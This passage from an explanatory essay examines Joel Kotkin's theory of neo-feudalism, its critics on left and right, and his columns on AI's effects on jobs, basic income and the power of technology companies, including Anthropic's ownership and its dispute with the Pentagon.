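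### Are technology companies still capitalist?

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, attacked theories that feudalism is returning in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), an essay in the New Left Review. He named Kotkin as the idea's most vocal proponent on the right, but argued mainly with the left. He complained that left and right now described the world in almost the same terms, and that the left had turned to feudalism because leftists could not explain the digital economy.

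His argument depends on how Marxists distinguish feudalism from capitalism. A medieval peasant had tools, animals and the use of some land, and the lord took part of the peasant's output by custom, law or force. Under capitalism, workers have none of these means of support, so they sell their labour for wages, while competition forces firms to keep investing and cutting costs. If Google merely collected rent on data, it would look more like a landlord than a manufacturer.

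Morozov replied that landlords don't spend as technology companies do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, increased its research and development budget from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020, while Amazon spent $42.7 billion that year and employed over a million people. He argued that Google makes a product, search results, and gives it away so that it can sell advertisers access to the people who use it. He added that talk of private lords hides the role of the American state, whose military spending and foreign policy helped Silicon Valley dominate the world.

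Cédric Durand, a French economist whose book *Technoféodalisme* Morozov had criticized, answered him in the New Left Review. Durand admitted that the resemblance to medieval Europe was "distant and incomplete". He described a world economy in which capital could no longer earn enough by making ordinary goods, and so needed political help, such as guaranteed monopolies and support for speculation. He also denied that the theory makes older forms of capitalism look better than they were. If the theory turns out to be wrong, he wrote, the existing Marxist critique still stands.

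The American political theorist Jodi Dean made a more concrete reply in New Left Review's *Same as It Ever Was*. She pointed out that companies can invest in order to destroy. Uber used investors' billions to subsidise rides and pay drivers extra until it was established in a city and could raise its fees. Dean has a point. Morozov's figures show that the technology companies are not idle, but a research budget doesn't measure how much competition a firm faces, because a monopolist may spend heavily to remain one.

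Kotkin can stay out of most of this dispute, because he doesn't say that capitalism has ended. In his 2019 essay, he accuses the companies of reflecting "the worst of American capitalism". He could accept everything Morozov says about Google's business and still hold that its owners belong to a closed upper class. He also takes the state into account. On the Hoover podcast, he complained that former defence and intelligence officials had testified against breaking up the technology companies, and said that most of these officials belonged to organisations with paid ties.

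Morozov also suggested a weaker word, "re-feudalization", for cases where one feature of feudalism returns without the rest. It would fit Kotkin's evidence better than "neo-feudalism" does.

Two essays in the socialist magazine Jacobin support Morozov's case. *Capitalism Is Changing, but Not Into "Neofeudalism"* (2025), by the historians David Addison and Merle Eisenberg, describes a shift within capitalism and criticizes the theory's supporters for relying on contradictory versions of the Middle Ages. *It's Not Neofeudalism, It's Hypercapitalism* (2026) argues that firms such as Google do more than siphon off other businesses' profits, because they build and run infrastructure that those businesses use. Kotkin would probably not mind much, because a country of renters who work for a few giant companies would alarm him whatever economists called it.

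### The same word on the left

Dean and Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, describe much the same society as Kotkin, in which a few technology owners control things that everyone else needs and the majority becomes dependent on them. Dean's *L'era del neofeudalesimo* (2020), the Italian version of *Neofeudalism* from the Los Angeles Review of Books, uses Kotkin's forecast of a propertyless underclass that works for the well-off as nannies, cooks, cleaners and personal trainers.

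They disagree about the cause. Varoufakis had announced by 2021 that techno-feudalism was replacing capitalism, and he defended the claim against Marxist critics in *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (2026). He blames "cloud capital", meaning networks of machines that produce no goods for sale but let their owners extract rent from users outside any real market. Dean blames the removal of limits on business, including worker protections, corporate taxes and public regulation. Kotkin thinks much regulation, especially of land, energy and small firms, holds ordinary people back. So Dean would restore many rules of the kind Kotkin would repeal, although both want to curb the largest companies.

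Dean, Varoufakis and Kotkin therefore propose different remedies. Dean looks to a class struggle led by what Novara Media's *Is This What Neofeudalism Looks Like?* calls a "servant vanguard", while Varoufakis wants cloud capital to be commonly owned. Kotkin wants more people to own private property. He hopes the yeomanry and serfs will form an alliance across party lines, based on economic interests. He supports restraints on technology monopolies and opposes a universal basic income. Dean summarised Kotkin's programme as subsidising and deregulating the industries that employ many people.

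Varoufakis wrote in 2026 that he had never imagined that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, would embrace his book. Morozov had worried about this kind of convergence. Kotkin and the two socialists share a complaint about Silicon Valley, but they want nearly opposite things on ownership.

Kotkin's proposals are also vague. He ends both magazine essays by calling for a revival of civic spirit and quoting the historian R. H. Tawney in praise of rebellion, but says little about which laws to pass. Bradford Littlejohn, a conservative Protestant scholar, came to a similar view in *The Specter of a New Serfdom* (American Reformer, 2022). He thought the 2020 book "important and valuable", admired its research and agreed that private wealth and power had become dangerously concentrated. But he found the proposals "scattered and vague" and objected that Kotkin had no better model than the America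 of the 1960s. Littlejohn would prefer something closer to the interdependent society that came before liberalism, which Kotkin considers part of the problem.

### Were the Middle Ages like this?

Littlejohn also thought the feudal comparison explained little. Kotkin lists low birth rates and rich "superstar cities" among the signs of neo-feudalism, but medieval families had many children, and medieval wealth and power were far less urban than ours.

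The comparison with the clergy has a similar weakness. Kotkin says that universities are trying to suppress the Western classics, as the early Church tried to suppress the memory of pagan civilisation. Some churchmen did distrust pagan books, but monks and clerics also copied them, and most of the Latin literature we have survives because of their work.

Medieval historians go further and doubt that there was a single "feudal system" to return to. In *"Medieval" as a Moral Argument* (2025), David Perry and Matthew Gabriele wrote that feudalism "just wasn't a thing". They rejected the usual story that private lords took over public powers after Rome fell, arguing that nobles were part of the government and that the line between public and private is a modern one. They think writers call something medieval mainly to condemn it, and that this spares capitalism from blame. In *We Have Always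 Lived Outside the Castle* (2026), a review of Dean's latest book in the magazine Public Books, Robert Yusef Rabiee also questions the popular picture of a dark age. He argues that some of the law and politics behind today's corporate power has been in continuous use since the Middle Ages, which would make "return" the wrong word for it.

Kotkin could drop the history and keep most of his argument, since concentrated wealth and expensive houses are problems whatever they are called. The idea of a serf would be harder for him to give up. Serfs inherited their status, owed labour or dues to a lord, and generally could not leave the land without his permission, whereas a young renter in Los Angeles can leave. Kotkin made this point himself on the Hoover podcast, saying that Americans have no internal passports and "can reinvent themselves". He had recently visited Texas and Florida, where the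 young people reminded him of those who came to Los Angeles in the 1970s and 1980s. He said the "opportunity horizon" still existed, but not in California or New York.

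## Artificial intelligence and the power of technology companies

Kotkin began writing about artificial intelligence in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and applied his existing ideas about class to it. He thinks AI strengthens the tech oligarchs and makes redundant many of the educated professionals who used to side with them.

### The first columns

In July 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence is the Crack Cocaine of the Digital Age*, Kotkin wrote that AI "may become" like the drug, giving the masses a high of ease and speed but little lasting benefit while enriching its dealers, the technology giants and autocratic governments. He allowed that it could help medicine, energy and transport, but he doubted that it would do much for the economy, citing the economist Robert Gordon, who thinks that recent digital technology has raised productivity far less than steam or electricity did.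 Kotkin also complained that the industry made its money from "ephemera", and said that the chip designer Nvidia had grown largely on video games and cryptocurrency. His description of Nvidia was already out of date, because the company's sales to data centres had overtaken its gaming sales in the year to January 2023.

In a September 2023 article for UnHerd, Kotkin argued that talk of AI threatening humanity, a fear 61% of Americans shared, "masks a more serious shift", the concentration of power in a few large firms. He argued that the internet had produced new independent companies, but that the existing technology giants were funding AI. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

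Kotkin used a test from Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google executive who invests in AI, to predict which jobs AI would threaten. A job is at risk if it follows a formula and involves little contact with people, so the head of an insurance company is safe but its analysts are not. AI would therefore hit professionals, the class that had been rising fastest. Their jobs had grown by 2.2% a year since 2001, compared with 0.4% for all jobs.

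Kotkin did not argue that AI poses no danger to humanity. A technology can be dangerous and also enrich a few firms, so evidence of the class shift is not evidence against that danger.

### Graduates as a welfare class

Kotkin argued in UnHerd on 27 May 2025 that AI may lead the Democrats to turn to a new kind of welfare that supports "the unemployed coder, screenwriter, paralegal or accountant". He wrote that graduates had replaced the blue-collar workers who left the party, and that AI now threatens the work graduates do, including law, accounting and psychology. He reprinted the column on his own site as *AI Could Turn Democrats Into the New Welfare Class*.

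Some of his evidence was weak. He called Google's 12,000 layoffs recent, but the company announced them in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out and too soon for it to have replaced many people. He also exaggerated when he wrote that nearly all college-educated professionals lean "overwhelmingly Democratic". The Pew Research Center's 2024 figures for all voters with degrees were 55% Democratic and 42% Republican.

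A month later, in New Geography's *AI is Killing Jobs and Fueling Campus Radicalism*, he described squeezed graduates as an "assertive and angry class" and recalled the educated people who had followed Lenin and the Nazis. He had presented graduates as possible welfare dependants in May, but by June he saw them as possible revolutionaries. Both could happen, but they would require different political responses.

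The left-wing site Wonkette was scathing about the May column. *Unhinged Ghouls At 'Unherd' Salivate Over Idea Of Democrats Losing Jobs* noted that Kotkin did not lament the job losses and that his only warning was against responding with a basic income. The critic thought he saw the losses as a "righteous comeuppance" for liberals. This is partly fair, since Kotkin sorted those losing out by party and offered them little beyond suggesting that young people might consider trade school. But he also wrote that worried young workers "have every reason to be concerned", and most of the gloating that Wonkette quoted came from UnHerd readers' comments.

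### Why he expects skilled manual workers to gain

Kotkin thinks mechanics, machinists and plumbers will do better than many graduates because their work is much harder to automate. He quoted Rony Abovitz, a virtual-reality and AI entrepreneur, who told him that the big winner would be the "sophisticated, technically capable blue-collar worker". AI also needs chip factories and other physical infrastructure, which people with practical skills must build. In his 2023 UnHerd column, Kotkin wrote that these workers could "shut down the whole infrastructure", which gave them bargaining power that office workers lacked. He called them perhaps the best hope of resisting a neo-feudal order, because skilled artisans had been at the forefront of democratic capitalism two centuries earlier.

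James Marriott (2025), a sympathetic columnist at The Times, told the history differently in *Tech Bros Threaten to Make Serfs of Us All*, crediting the end of feudalism to a literate middle class of merchants, lawyers and journalists. Kotkin expects AI to squeeze lawyers and journalists. If Marriott is right, AI is weakening the kind of people who ended feudalism, and plumbers may not be able to play the same role.

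By May 2026, Kotkin had made this part of a larger forecast, arguing in *Goodbye, Information Age* that the economy was turning back towards energy, weapons, spacecraft and other physical goods. He teaches a graduate course on AI's social effects with his podcast partner, Marshall Toplansky, and many of their students feared for their jobs. He found little such fear at a trade school in Newark, Ohio. In a 2025 column, he reported that trade-school enrolment rose by 10% between 2020 and 2023 while college enrolment fell.

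The argument about automation is reasonable, at least until robots improve, but trainees' confidence is not evidence that they are right. If many more people learn trades, they will also compete for work and hold wages down. Kotkin himself does not expect all manual workers to gain. In 2023 he listed warehouse workers among the most prominent losers from automation.

His liking for physical production also explains why he attacks the oligarchs but praises some of their companies. He named makers of drones, spaceships and robots among the winners from AI, and thought Texas was well placed to attract them. PJ Media's *This Is Why the AI Revolution Will Crush Blue States* (2025) quoted him as saying that such firms see AI "not as an end but a tool". His columns in June 2026 included "SpaceX IPO Will Bolster American Tech Supremacy" and another on the jobs that SpaceX's spinoffs were bringing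 to El Segundo, near Los Angeles. But Elon Musk runs SpaceX, and in 2023 Kotkin listed Musk first among those "poised to dominate" AI. SpaceX took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2026, so it now fits both the group of companies Kotkin praises and the group he criticises.

### The founders and basic income

Kotkin bases his account of what the oligarchs want mainly on technology journalist Gregory Ferenstein's interviews with 147 founders of internet companies. Ferenstein concluded that a growing share of wealth would come from "a smaller slice of very talented or original people" and that everyone else would live on gig work and government aid. In a 2025 New Geography column, *Gavin Newsom's American Dystopia*, Kotkin added that the founders had shown little interest in spreading property ownership.

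Kotkin has used the interviews in columns from 2023, 2025 and 2026, but they can't support all the conclusions he draws from them. He dates them to "almost a decade ago", well before ChatGPT. In 2023 he cited them to show that executives were "already planning" for a vast class without useful work, but people can expect an outcome without planning or wanting it. Also, most founders of internet companies are not oligarchs.

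Kotkin thinks a universal basic income would make that future permanent. He notes that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have supported the idea. He argues that ruling classes in every stage of capitalism have offered welfare to strengthen their own position. In his view, a basic income would let companies automate jobs and resist unions while the state took responsibility for people's incomes. The 2025 column begins with an imagined President Gavin Newsom, who makes a deal with ten giant firms and introduces a basic income to prevent a revolt. Kotkin also fears "a new kind of dependency" among people who have lost their economic purpose.

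The fear of dependency has limited support so far. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group. A permanent payment might have a larger effect, since these recipients knew the money would stop.

Kotkin has a better argument about ownership. A basic income doesn't change who owns the companies, and a government can cut a payment more easily than it can confiscate a house. But he overlooks a proposal close to his own ideal from Altman, one of the oligarchs he accuses of wanting to keep people dependent. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman suggested taxing large companies in their own shares and distributing shares and cash to every adult citizen, which would spread property as well as income.

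### The backlash and the barons

In March 2026, Kotkin sounded more alarmed than he had three years earlier. He wrote in *When the AI Revolution is Over, Trades May Be the Only Jobs Left* that the biggest long-range danger to liberal democracies was technology that threatened to replace humanity, not Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin.

His June column, *The Anti-AI Backlash is Building Against Tech Oligarchs Playing God*, described a revolt that crossed party lines. Students had booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman. Opposition to data centres had spread from California progressives to conservative Idaho, and Americans favoured some regulation of AI by 20 to one. Kotkin thought people had good reason to feel threatened. He granted that chatbots "can already outperform most college graduates" in analysis, basic writing and computation, a modest claim by then. He also repeated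 his earlier comparison of AI to crack cocaine, this time without the "may", calling it "this crack cocaine of the digital age".

In October, Kotkin's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (spiked, 2026) described a private dinner at which Trump and Xi met the heads of technology companies. Kotkin thought the businessmen held the real power, although the press saw them as paying homage. He compared them to the barons who confronted King John at Runnymede in 1215 and made him accept Magna Carta, which limited royal power. He had already made this comparison in March. He wrote that Trump was "clearly cowed" and had called for only light supervision of AI.

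In the October column, Kotkin reported that employees of leading AI firms had given almost ten times as much to Democrats as to Republicans. He quoted Jim Wunderman, a former head of the Bay Area Council, who said that chief executives go along with this because they "fear their employees". This fits badly with the comparison to barons, because it suggests that the executives defer to their employees' politics.

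Kotkin changed his mind mainly about what AI can do. In 2023 he doubted that it would make businesses more productive. By October 2026 he was citing an estimate by the accounting firm PwC, first published in 2017, that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. He now questioned who would get the wealth from AI rather than whether it would create any. His views on the power of established technology companies, basic income and skilled manual work hardly changed. He also kept using some of the same evidence, citing a 2023 poll on the threat to civilisation in columns in March and June 2026.

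### Who owns the AI companies?

Kotkin conceded in October that some AI companies might join the elite, but said that many were "largely owned" by the existing giants. He cited an analysis as recent, though it was from December 2023.

The largest AI start-ups no longer fit this description. Big technology companies own large minority stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reported that Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.6% by converting loans it holds into shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and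 the Chinese financial site 金融界 was still reporting that figure in July 2026.

The newcomers have themselves grown powerful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put the company's quarterly revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also depends on its start-up partner, OpenAI, which brought it $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of its revenue, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Kotkin was therefore wrong to contrast AI with the internet era, when new companies could become giants.

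The incumbents still have a strong hold over Anthropic, more through contracts than through shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses what it buys. About 44% of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI, keep a fee and can see its prices. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that they created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

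This supports Kotkin's older picture of the giants as landlords better than his claim about ownership. It also gives some support to his prediction that the giants would survive a crash. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to spend about $895 billion in total, so a long fall in demand would hurt it more than companies with large profits from other businesses. But the founders' special share concentrates power in a different way, by giving seven people control of a $1.5 trillion company. None of them was an oligarch when Kotkin published his book on neo-feudalism in 2020.

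### Are graduates losing their jobs?

Kotkin often cites the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found high unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering. The rates the bank published in 2025, 6.1% and 7.5%, came from a 2023 survey. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain much of that early unemployment.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford provide better evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which uses millions of payroll records to compare workers by age and by how much of their work AI can do. After accounting for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs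 had held steady or grown.

Other studies find much less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1%. A more recent Stanford policy brief found no large-scale job destruction so far, according to Bertolami (2026), in *What Happened To The So-Called AI Job Apocalypse?*

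These results are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their employment barely shows in the total. Kotkin is probably right that AI has made it harder for some graduates to start a career, but there is little sign yet of the broad class of redundant professionals he predicts. Most of the data also predates the strongest models. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) allows that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, create new ones, or do all of these together.

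The decline in labour's share of income fits Kotkin's general account of class better than his account of AI, because most of it came before ChatGPT. Pay and benefits fell from about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to roughly 52% by 2022. In December 2026, International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* that the share was 49.6% in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

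### Are the companies stronger than governments?

Kotkin often measures the companies' power by comparing their market value with the size of national economies. In March and May 2026 he wrote that the top technology firms were together worth more than China's gross domestic product (GDP). In October he wrote that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were each worth more than Italy's or Canada's GDP.

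This compares a company's market value, which is the price today of a claim on all its future profits, with GDP, which is the value of what a country produces in a single year. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is about the same as Indonesia's GDP. But at its third-quarter rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year, which is closer to the GDP of Slovenia. Even comparing revenue with GDP overstates Anthropic's output, because GDP leaves out what producers buy from each other, and Anthropic buys enormous amounts of computing.

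Market value is some indication of influence, since rich companies can pay for lobbying and buy up rivals. But governments can tax, ban and punish companies, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026), although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The news site Semafor included "Trump risk" in the headline of its report on the company's share sale, *Founder control,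 Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

At Runnymede the barons forced the king to accept limits on his power. Anthropic's case is nearly the opposite, since the company asked the government for two limits and the government punished it.

The lack of a federal law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, supports Kotkin more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major bills, none of which had passed. If Americans want regulation by 20 to one, the companies' lobbying is an obvious explanation for the delay, but Congress is also slow to pass many popular measures, and some members fear falling behind China. California and New York have passed their own laws despite industry opposition. The companies seem able to delay national rules that would bind all of them, but this influence did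 not protect Anthropic when the government singled it out.
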